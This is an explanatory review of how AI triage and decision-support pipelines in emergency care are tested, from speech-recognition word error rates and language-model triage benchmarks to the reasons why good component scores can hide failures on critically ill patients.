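# Component benchmarks and end-to-end clinical validation of AI decision support in emergency care

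## What is an AI decision-support pipeline in emergency care, and how can it be tested?

Decision-support software in emergency care gives staff information or advice about a patient while they are deciding what to do. It may suggest how urgent the case is, name a likely diagnosis, or show the relevant treatment protocol. Many newer designs start from speech. A microphone records the conversation, and a series of programs turns it into a recommendation on a screen. The pipeline is the whole chain from the patient or the microphone to the clinical action, including the software, the display and the clinician. The clinician is included because advice can affect the patient only if someone acts on it. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) similarly say in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that how well such a system works depends partly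 on how it, its users and their workplace interact.

A component benchmark tests one part of the pipeline on inputs prepared for that part. For example, a speech recogniser might transcribe a set of recordings, or a language model might answer typed case descriptions. An end-to-end validation runs the whole pipeline, as staff will use it, on real or realistic inputs, and testers judge its final output or its effect. Component benchmarks are cheaper and quicker, but good scores on them do not guarantee that the whole pipeline is safe.

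### Three settings and the decision made in each

Dispatchers in the emergency call centre have the least information to work with, usually only a caller's voice. They must work out how urgent the case is, where it is, whether to escalate, and what the caller should do before help comes. Jin, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, describe dispatchers doing this while relaying updates to the crew on the road. They report that crews in the United States respond to more than 37 million calls a year and take about seven minutes on average to arrive, or thirteen in rural areas.

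Once the ambulance crew reaches the patient, its main decision is which protocol to follow, meaning which set sequence of steps for one type of emergency. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues, 2024) describes a middle-aged patient who collapses in a shopping mall after complaining of chest pain. The responders find no pulse and no breathing, so they choose the cardiac arrest protocol and start CPR, check the heart rhythm, give drugs and support the airway. They have to keep choosing as the patient's condition changes, and afterwards they write up the incident from memory.

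*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) divides emergency department care into three phases: triage, then diagnosis and assessment, then disposition, which is the decision to discharge the patient or admit them to a ward or intensive care. At triage, a nurse talks briefly with each new patient, takes vital signs, and decides how urgent the condition is. The nurse also decides where in the department the patient will go, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*.

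The urgency category is called the triage level, and most scales have five. Many American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention are assigned level 1, and high-risk patients level 2. The nurse then sorts stable patients by the resources they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. According to teaching slides from the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center, patients expected to need several resources are level 3, those expected to need one are level 4, and those expected to need none are level 5. Hong Kong's public hospitals use a similar five-level scale but attach target treatment times of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes to the levels, as listed in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. Because the levels have different meanings on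 the two scales, a system that does well on one may need new testing on the other.

### One patient through the pipeline

Imagine a man of 58 with chest pain who walks into an emergency department where the triage nurse wears a microphone. After talking to him, the nurse dictates this report:

> This man is 58 and walked in with his wife. He has had tight pain in the middle of his chest since six this morning, when he was carrying boxes up the stairs at home. The pain does not ease when he rests. He feels a little sick but has no trouble breathing. He smokes and takes tablets for blood pressure. He has never had heart trouble. His pulse is 96, blood pressure 150 over 90, and oxygen 97 percent. He has no allergies that he knows of. His wife has brought his tablets.

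The microphone picks up every sound in the room, including a passing trolley and the conversation at the next desk, and outputs a digital audio signal. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the speech in that signal into a transcript. An extraction program, often itself a language model, then reduces the transcript to a short list of facts, such as age 58, central chest pain, onset 06:00 on exertion, relief with rest "no", smoker, and pulse 96. Anything the list has no place for tends to be lost at this step.

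The retrieval step turns the facts into a search query, compares it with a store of guideline passages, and passes on the few that match best, including one that calls for an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) within ten minutes of arrival. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to process and generate language, then receives the facts, the passages and a standing instruction from the developers, and produces a few lines of advice: possible heart attack, suggest ESI level 2, ECG now.

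The screen's layout determines how much of those lines the nurse sees. It might show a coloured "2" and one sentence, with the reasons a click away. The nurse can also see the man's colour and manner, which a microphone can't pick up. The nurse then accepts, changes or ignores the advice and makes a decision. In the last stage, a colleague acts on that decision by recording the ECG and finding the man a monitored bed.

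Apart from the nurse, each stage receives only the output of the stage before it, so the LLM cannot check a doubtful word against the audio.

Working prototypes differ in their steps. Weerasinghe and colleagues built one for ambulance crews that transcribes speech from smart glasses in four-second segments. A small language model ranks the possible protocols, and the glasses display the top one. The developers aimed to give new feedback every four seconds, because even accurate advice is useless once the crew has moved on. Jin and colleagues add a video branch that estimates heart rate from slight colour changes in the patient's face. Their extraction step is also meant to correct transcription errors, such as "arts" for "ards" (acute respiratory distress syndrome). The Hong Kong triage study adds retrieval, and its LLM receives past cases as well as the local guideline.

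### Measuring the transcript

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the transcript with a correct human one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$). It then divides the total by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

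Suppose the recogniser transcribes the nurse's 100-word report correctly except that it drops the "not" from the fourth sentence. WER is then (0 + 1 + 0)/100, or 1%, but the transcript now reads as if the patient's pain eases when he rests. Chest pain that comes with effort and goes with rest is the usual pattern of stable angina, which is often less urgent, while pain that persists at rest may be a heart attack. A transcript with "tablet" for "tablets" both times, "stair" for "stairs", and no "in" in the last sentence would have a higher WER, 4%, but would not mislead anyone.

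Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on WER. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, point out that WER gives every error the same weight, and add a medical word error rate that covers only diagnoses, procedures and drug names. That measure would catch one of their examples, in which the asthma drug salbutamol was transcribed as "salicylate". It would probably miss the "not" dropped from the nurse's report, because "not" isn't in any of those categories. *Beyond WER* (2026) uses a negation error rate, the percentage of dialogues in which at least one clinically relevant finding flips between present and absent. This would flag the nurse's report if the scoring software counts relief with rest as clinically relevant. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had clinicians label each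 discrepancy as having no, minimal or significant clinical impact.

### Measuring the advice

Scoring the advice requires a reference standard, the answer that testers treat as correct. It may be the judgment of an expert panel or an outcome that doctors confirm later, such as a heart attack shown by blood tests.

Three main measures describe how well a system answers a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain and 50 of them are having a heart attack. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 45 of the 50, and also flags 95 of the other 950. Its positive predictive value is 45 out of 140, or about 32%. If the system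 moves to a setting where only 10 in 1,000 are having a heart attack, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 9 of them and 99 others. Its positive predictive value falls to about 8%, and staff must answer 11 false alarms for every true one, up from about two.

Triage levels need other measures because they are ordered. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than their condition requires, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Over-triage uses up beds and staff time, while under-triage can leave a dangerously ill person in the waiting room. Srirag and colleagues point out that missing a patient bound for intensive care is far worse than overrating one bound for an ordinary ward. The under-triage rate also depends on which patients a paper counts. If 100 of 1,000 patients truly need level 1 or 2 and the system under-triages 20 of them, the rate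 is 20% of urgent patients but 2% of all arrivals.

Plain agreement with the reference can flatter a system, since most patients fall into one or two middle levels and a guess will often match. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Suppose the system and the expert each put 70% of patients in level 3 and 30% in level 2. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of patients. If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is 0.21/0.42, which is 0.5.

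Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the commonly used squared weights, placing a level 2 patient in level 5 carries nine times the penalty of placing them in level 3. Srirag and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for triage because plain accuracy treats small and dangerous errors alike. But weighted kappa gives the same penalty for placing a level 2 patient in level 4 as for placing a level 4 patient in level 2, so readers also need the under-triage rate.

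### The order of tests

The stages of evaluation follow a fairly settled sequence, but the field had no agreed names for them when Vasey and colleagues wrote, and usage still varies.

| Test | What happens | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Component benchmark | One part runs alone on inputs prepared for it | How well does this part do its own job when its input is what the testers intended? |
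| Recorded-case test | The system runs on stored cases or recordings, with no effect on care | Would the software have given the right output on past patients? |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live patients, and the staff treating them cannot see its output | Does the software still perform on the patients and data that arrive at this site today? |
| Early live evaluation | A small group of clinicians sees the output and may use it in real care | Can these staff use it safely, and what does it change in how they work? |
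| Comparative trial | Researchers compare care with and without the system, ideally by random assignment | Are patients or services better off with it? |

A recorded-case test covers only the stages of the pipeline after the point where the recording enters. Playing the original audio into the system tests every software stage, while starting from a typed summary leaves out speech recognition. Srirag and colleagues warn that triage tests typically use records containing information from later in the visit, which the triage nurse did not have. A recorded-case test also ends once the system displays its output, unless the researchers have clinicians act on that output in a simulation.

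A silent trial avoids the problem of hindsight because the data arrive as they would in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a similar sequence for heart-rhythm drugs, lists what to monitor at this stage: missing data, delays, and how often the model is given patients of a kind it does not cover. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods for these trials vary widely and that no formal guidelines exist. Because staff never see the output, a silent trial cannot show what they would do with it.

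Vasey and colleagues define live use as use in which the decisions made have a direct impact on patient care. An early live evaluation studies clinicians as well as patients, and researchers record details such as why a nurse did not follow the system's advice. The developers may adjust the system during the study if they do so safely and report the changes. A control group is optional because these studies are usually too small to show whether care improves. A comparative trial needs many more patients and usually a system that stays the same throughout, because changes make it hard to tell which version produced the result.

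## How well do speech recognisers and language models score on emergency-care tests?

Researchers have mostly tested speech recognisers and language models separately, on recordings and stored cases instead of live patients. On simulated ambulance recordings, the best of four recognisers made almost one error for every three words. One language model correctly answered 90% of the questions in an emergency medicine examination, but when seven newer models assigned triage levels to real patients, the best matched the hospital's physicians only about 60% of the time.

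### Speech recognisers

Moser and colleagues at the Bern University of Applied Sciences measured how background noise affects six systems that transcribe German. They used a text-to-speech program to voice 99 emergency dialogues, which an earlier project had generated from a critical care database. They then mixed each recording with four kinds of noise (people talking indoors, road traffic, a crowded public space such as a station, and the inside of an ambulance) at five levels, ranging from speech about 18 decibels louder than the noise to speech 2 decibels quieter. This gave 1,980 recordings, and the original scripts served as the correct transcripts.

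To calculate Moser and colleagues' medical word error rate, software compares the words in each error with a German dictionary of diagnoses, procedures and drug names, and accepts close matches. They left out expressions such as "collapsed", "no pulse" and "short of breath" because they wanted to know how well a system could fill in ambulance forms, and they accept that a tool for live triage may need them. The omission is serious for triage because staff often judge urgency from such words.

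The commercial Swiss system recapp had the lowest error rates. The table shows how many percentage points higher the other systems' rates were, after adjusting for the type and level of noise.

| System | Word error rate | Medical word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper v3 Turbo | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Whisper v3 Medium | +3.9 | +4.0 |
| Whisper v3 Large | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| Vosk DE 0.21 | +15.6 | +8.3 |
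| RescueSpeech | +51.8 | +34.4 |

RescueSpeech came last by a long way, although its developers had tuned it on German rescue dialogues. They had only about 1.6 hours of these dialogues, while recapp's developers had several thousand hours of Swiss and High German speech. The gaps between the systems show that recapp did best, but not whether it is good enough to use. Judging that requires recapp's own error rates, which Moser and colleagues put in a supplement.

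Loud noise affected word error rate (WER) more than the choice between the better systems did. When noise drowned out the speech, WER was 19.6 points higher and medical WER 16.7 points higher than in the quietest recordings. When the speech was 8 decibels above the noise, the increase was under 2 points. The crowded public space was the hardest setting, adding 7.9 points to WER compared with traffic, while the ambulance interior added 1.9 and indoor talking less than 1. Errors in the crowded setting included "intranasal" for "intravenous" and "oxygen mass" for "oxygen mask".

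Moser and colleagues also scored how closely each transcript matched its script in overall meaning, using an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. This score fell by only 0.04 at the loudest noise level, which they took as a sign that the core meaning was preserved better than the wording. That interpretation is probably too generous, because RescueSpeech lost only 0.08 on the same score despite its very high WER. The dialogues averaged about 1,670 words, so changing one drug's route hardly alters the overall topic.

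The test used synthetic voices, which do not hesitate, cry out or slur as real speakers can. Moser and colleagues think synthetic audio may make the task harder in some cases, but that poor microphones and patients in pain could raise error rates in real use. They call for tests on real ambulance audio, which is still very rare.

Two other teams used recordings of people acting out emergencies. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran four commercial engines (Google's Speech-to-Text Clinical Conversation, OpenAI's Speech-to-Text, Amazon Transcribe Medical and Azure Speech-to-Text) on 40 simulated ambulance recordings. They checked the transcripts against 23 categories of information in an ambulance record instead of counting wrong words. They reported the F1 score, which combines positive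 predictive value and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

Google's engine did best overall. Scores reached 1.0 for mental state and 0.917 for allergies, but only 0.650 for treatment and 0.577 for medication, and all four engines did poorly on those two. Both are among the most important categories, because a receiving hospital needs to know what the crew has already given. There were only 40 recordings, so some of the perfect scores may be based on a handful of mentions.

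*EgoEMS* (Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents about 20 hours of video, sound and motion data from 233 simulated emergencies. Most of the 62 participants belonged to ambulance and rescue squads. To choose a speech recogniser to transcribe the dataset, the team compared four on ten randomly selected, hand-transcribed samples. Gemini 2.5 had a word error rate of 0.31, Google Speech-to-Text had 0.59, and two tools built on Whisper had 0.62 and 0.68.

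The team describes the 0.31 as a sign of high reliability. That may be true for a first draft that people then correct, as they did here, but nobody corrects the transcript for a live assistant. The comparison was also uneven, because Gemini received a long instruction that explained the ambulance setting and told it to drop irrelevant talk. The team credits that instruction for Gemini's lead. With only ten samples, one bad recording could move the average.

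Even a perfect transcript would not capture everything a responder does. In the same paper, the team transcribed the audio with a version of Whisper and asked GPT-4o which step of care the responder was performing at each moment. GPT-4o was right 38% of the time, while a model that used video and the motion of the responder's smartwatch reached 61%. The team's explanation is that responders do not always say what they are doing.

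### Examination questions

Language models do best on examinations. *AI performance in emergency medicine fellowship examination* (Şan, Akkan Öz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on all 60 multiple-choice questions from Türkiye's first fellowship examination in emergency medicine, held in December 2024. The national examination body wrote the questions and supplied the answers. Each model answered every question on three separate days, and a question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The scores were 90.0% for ChatGPT-4o, 83.3% for Claude 3.5, 80.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 76.7% for DeepSeek R1. With so few questions, only the difference between ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 was statistically significant.

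ChatGPT-4o answered 58 questions correctly at least once but only 54 in all three attempts, an inconsistency that a single attempt would not have shown. Only two questions included images. Under the rule that all three attempts must be correct, DeepSeek R1 got neither right and the other models got one each. Emergency staff routinely read heart tracings and scans, so two questions are a limited test of that skill.

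An examination question also gives the relevant facts, correctly stated, and lists the right answer among five options. At triage, someone has to get those facts from a frightened person and reach a decision without a list of options.

### Triage levels for real patients

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They converted each record into a short English case description with the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them. They gave every model the same instruction to state the ESI level, the right clinic and a yes or no on admission. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time, which is itself a judgment that can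 be wrong.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average shift in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

A negative shift means the model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. The figures above come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives different figures, with a kappa of about 0.467 and a raw accuracy of 61.7% for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.

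No single column is enough to judge a model. DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often than Gemini did, but their kappas are almost the same, partly because squared weights barely penalise a one-level miss. ChatGPT-5 Instant has the smallest average shift but the worst kappa, which can happen when patients placed too high and too low cancel out in the average. None of the three columns gives the under-triage rate.

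Each model's score also excludes cases where it returned an answer in the wrong format or named a clinic that did not exist, although in a working pipeline such an answer would leave the nurse with no advice. This removed 3,794 of DeepSeek's cases, or 9.6%. Counting them as errors would lower its exact agreement from 59.4% to about 54%.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best at choosing the clinic, matching the physicians in 67.1% of cases. It was strong where the complaint points to a part of the body or an age group, with an F1 score of 0.872 for ophthalmology and 0.849 for paediatrics. It scored only 0.185 for the shock room, where the destination depends on how ill the patient is, and 0.235 for the fast track for minor cases. Nedos and colleagues suggest that missing vital signs partly explain these lower scores. ChatGPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians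 had admitted.

A German study suggests that the wording of the instruction is another cause of low scores. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used data from all 16,107 adults who walked into one university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received the complaint category, vital signs and other triage notes, and their answers were compared with the ESI levels that specialised nurses had assigned. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only an instruction that took the model through the decision in structured steps reached the top of that range. Benning and colleagues conclude that such instructions matter more than the model's size or design.

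The Thessaloniki instruction told the models to apply the ESI algorithm but asked only for final answers in a fixed format. They might have scored higher with a stepwise instruction. The two sets of kappas are not directly comparable, though, because the hospitals had different patients and a different profession set the reference levels at each.

Benning and colleagues also compared the confidence each model expressed with how often it was right. The average gap ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points, and the models were systematically overconfident. When the researchers reran cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them. Agreement on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice was low for every model, with a kappa of 0.30 at most. The study covered adults who walked in, so it leaves out children and ambulance patients, and the ambulance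 patients are likely to include many of the sickest.

### Triage from recorded conversations

Triage starts with a conversation, which case descriptions leave out. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, came closer to real triage by recording nurses as they interviewed patients in Lille, France. Trained staff transcribed the recordings by hand, so the study did not test speech recognition. Three senior emergency physicians read each transcript with the vital signs and agreed on a level of the French triage scale, without seeing the nurse's choice or the patient's outcome.

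URGENTIAPARSE performed best of the three models. It feeds the output of FlauBERT, a fairly small French language model, into a conventional classifier. Lansiaux and colleagues report that it agreed exactly with the panel in 90.0% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.800. The levels the nurses assigned matched the panel's in 30.3% of cases.

Those figures probably overstate the model's ability greatly. It was trained on 526 patients and tested on 131 others. Its accuracy was 100% on the training patients and about 50% on the test patients, which the paper calls severe overfitting, meaning that the model had memorised its examples. Scoring all 657 patients together would give (526 + 65.5)/657, or 90.0%, which matches the headline figure. The paper's results for the two most urgent classes also cover all 90 patients in those classes, though only about 19 of them were in the test group. About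 54% of the patients were in a single class, so always choosing that class would have done at least as well as the model on new patients.

The 657 patients were also an unusual group. They made up only 0.9% of the 73,236 visits in those seven months, because fewer than ten volunteer nurses made recordings, probably in calmer moments. Four patients were in the most urgent class, so a model that under-triaged all of them would lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

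*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also used real triage conversations, from South Korea. As its title indicates, the study focused on non-critical triage, so it cannot provide the missing evidence on urgent cases either.

Most published tests of newer models use invented cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi 3.0, Qwen 3.8-MAX and Ant Afu on 50 case descriptions written by the researchers, covering ten kinds of urological emergency, such as testicular torsion. Some cases contain deliberately misleading clues, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses. But the researchers chose how many hard cases to include, so accuracy on this set is not an estimate of the error rate in a department.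 The models that led in Thessaloniki already have successors on this list, so the kappas from that study are more useful for deciding what a triage test has to measure than for judging what current models can do.

### Diagnosis from unedited records

The strongest result for a language model comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o with two experienced physicians on 76 real patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Models and physicians received the same unedited text from the patients' records at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

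Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The figures below show the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better physician was right for 42. Its lead shrank as more information became available, and the differences were significant only at the first two moments. The blinding worked well, since the graders answered "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists when asked to guess the source.

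An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the methods in more detail, for a slightly larger set of 79 patients. All of them were admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit, so the model never had to recognise a patient with nothing serious wrong. The two graders had also set each patient's final diagnosis after reading the whole record, including follow-up visits. The competing physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

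The triage text included the nurse's note, the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and the urgency level already assigned. The model therefore had a trained person's observations and first guess, at least some of which would be missing in a pipeline that starts from a microphone. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians also rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems, but the records contained no sound or images.

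Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because it tested diagnostic accuracy, whereas decisions in the department usually concern triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objecting to a press release that described the task as emergency room decisions.

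In the same paper, the researchers tested o1-preview, an earlier release, on teaching cases and measured the share of must-not-miss diagnoses that it listed at triage. The median was 92%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or human physicians, so a model's advantage in naming the likely diagnosis may not extend to catching dangerous ones.

### Harm and bias

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how harmful wrong answers are. NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark, uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Expert physicians rated the possible actions for harm, and the researchers used these ratings to score the advice of 31 models. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. This percentage does not transfer directly to an emergency department because the cases are not emergencies and the benchmark leaves out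 the clinician who might catch a bad suggestion.

A high average can also hide errors that affect particular patients. Researchers can look for these by changing one detail of a record, such as the patient's race or a stigmatising remark, and checking whether the triage level changes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* and found biases that depended on the combination of sex and race. Nedos and colleagues could not check for racial or ethnic differences because the hospital's records did not include ethnicity.

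The NOHARM study also compared each model's safety score with its results on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.64. The benchmark results can therefore account for 37% to 41% of the variation in safety between models (the square of the correlations). A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark results would have only a weak guide to how often the model's advice could harm someone.

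## Why do good scores at each stage not add up to a safe system?

A hospital may have good scores for its speech recogniser and its language model, but no score for the two working together. Multiplying the two scores can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Even a close estimate is only an average, so it does not show whether the errors fall on people with sprained ankles or people with heart attacks.

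### Multiplying the scores

If a recogniser keeps the important facts for 95% of patients, and a language model gives the right advice for 92%, multiplication predicts that the pair will be right for about 87%. That prediction holds under three conditions:

- The two stages make their errors independently. A patient whose facts the recogniser loses is no harder for the language model than any other patient.
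- Each stage meets the same cases in the pipeline as in its own test, and does equally well on them.
- The language model always fails when its input is bad, because the product counts a patient as a success only if both stages succeed.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the conditions of independence and equal accuracy for models that solve two linked problems. It also shows that the calculation fails under a scoring rule that some benchmarks use, which counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time and gets two attempts. It has a 75% chance of solving each problem at least once, and multiplying those chances gives 56%. But the chance that at least one of two runs solves both problems is only 44%. A nurse who runs the model once has a 25% chance of getting both problems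 solved.

Several teams have directly compared models' accuracy on combined problems with their accuracy on the separate parts, mostly using mathematics. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) links pairs of school math problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next, then compares accuracy on the pair with the product of the accuracies on each problem alone. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic one. Models averaged 51% on the combined questions, 29 percentage points below their results on the separate steps, and the gap was just as large for models trained to reason at length.

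Some of these gaps come from scoring errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model, the model handled the steps but failed the full problem. A review by another language model traced 22% to 29% of those failures to grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the scoring program could not read. After the researchers removed these, 24% to 37% of families still showed the gap. None of the tests involved patients, but they show that the product of the step scores can be too high even when every step gets clean input.

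### One thousand patients

In a hypothetical emergency department, 50 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. The speech recogniser there preserves the key facts for 96% of ordinary patients but only 80% of critical ones, because critical patients may be breathless or confused and often have several people talking at once around them.

When the facts are intact, the language model gives the right triage level to 92% of ordinary patients and 90% of critical ones. When the facts are damaged, it is right for only 30% of critical patients but still right for 80% of ordinary ones, because most ordinary patients have a minor problem that is clear from the remaining facts.

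| | Ordinary | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Facts intact | 912 | 40 | 952 |
| Right, from intact facts | 839 | 36 | 875 |
| Right, from damaged facts | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Right in total | 869 | 39 | 908 |
| Wrong | 81 | 11 | 92 |

Tested alone, the recogniser would score 95.2%, and the language model, given intact facts for all 1,000 patients, would score 91.9%. Multiplying the two scores gives 87.5%, but the pipeline is right for 90.8% of patients. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 33 patients whom the language model places correctly despite damaged facts.

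Although the pipeline did better overall than its component scores predicted, it fails 11 of the 50 critical patients (22%), compared with 8.5% of ordinary patients. Based on the language model's own test on critical patients, a developer would have expected only five failures. Seven of the 11 failures began with facts that the recogniser had damaged.

Overall accuracy hardly registers any of this. A system that failed all 50 critical patients would still be right for 87% of arrivals.

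### Errors concentrated in the sickest

Measured results sometimes show the same pattern. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers scored 150 answers from each of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. Fifty of the answers concerned high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, all answers | Under-triage, high-risk answers |
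|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Weighted kappa was between 0.84 and 0.92, which most readers would take as excellent agreement. Part of the difference between the columns is unavoidable, because a patient who can safely stay at home cannot be assigned a lower level. The high-risk rates are also based on small numbers, with only four errors for ChatGPT-5.5.

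The pattern is not universal. In the urology test by Cai and colleagues, the models generally recognised cases that needed immediate emergency evaluation. They more often confused routine outpatient cases with those suited to observation at home. A hospital therefore has to measure which kinds of cases a system gets wrong.

The danger grows when the same patients cause errors at several stages. A breathless patient gives the speech recogniser broken speech, and may also have an unusual illness that the language model handles badly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for this problem in chains of language models that grade medical text. Developers measure each stage's error rate on the clinical task and estimate how far the errors coincide before calculating the combined error. They also look for cases in which every stage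 fails together, such as rare diseases, atypical presentations and patients from underrepresented groups. The procedure would also suit a triage pipeline, but estimating how far errors coincide requires running the stages on the same patients, which is already a step towards end-to-end testing.

### Inputs that change at the handover

A language model tested on tidy case descriptions may be used in a pipeline that gives it a transcript with two speakers run together or a list with a missing vital sign. Noise in the room can also cause errors in the transcript that make the model's advice worse.

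Even accurately recorded speech can be disorganized. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on deciding which clinical problem took priority. Five of them got 39 of 40 cleanly written cases right. The researchers then presented the same clinical content with emotional language, contradictory statements and events out of order, as patients often tell it, and the models' results diverged sharply. Scores on the clean cases would not have helped a hospital choose between those five.

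The retrieval step creates a similar gap, because a benchmark that supplies the right guideline passage in effect tests a pipeline with perfect retrieval. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions. When the models received relevant evidence written by clinicians, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. When software had to find the evidence, some measures improved, but the models were less safe than with the clinician-written evidence. For every safety measure, the condition explained more of the variation than the model family did. These were multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures will not carry over to triage.

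### Cases assembled in advance

A benchmark case also arrives with its facts already collected, often by a person who knew the diagnosis.

In an early experiment, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to receive all of a patient's information at once. Their 2024 paper, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an American emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. In one version of the test, each model received the full information at the start. In the other, it received only the history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before naming a diagnosis.

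| Model | All information supplied | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The models often settled on a diagnosis too early. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although every guideline recommends one. The models also misformatted a request about once every two to four patients, and sometimes requested tools that did not exist. In a live pipeline, the next program would have to handle these requests.

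Extra information also sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed gallbladder inflammation 18.5 points more accurately when given only the history and the radiology reports than when given all the information.

All three models derive from Llama 2 and are several generations old, so their accuracies are out of date. The comparison is still useful because the models and patients stayed the same, and the loss of 11 to 13 points came from changing who gathered the facts. Interactive work remained difficult for newer models in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests them in conversations involving a doctor, a patient and the patient's record. They averaged 57.3% of the available marks for discharge planning and 67% to 68% for medication safety and treatment response.

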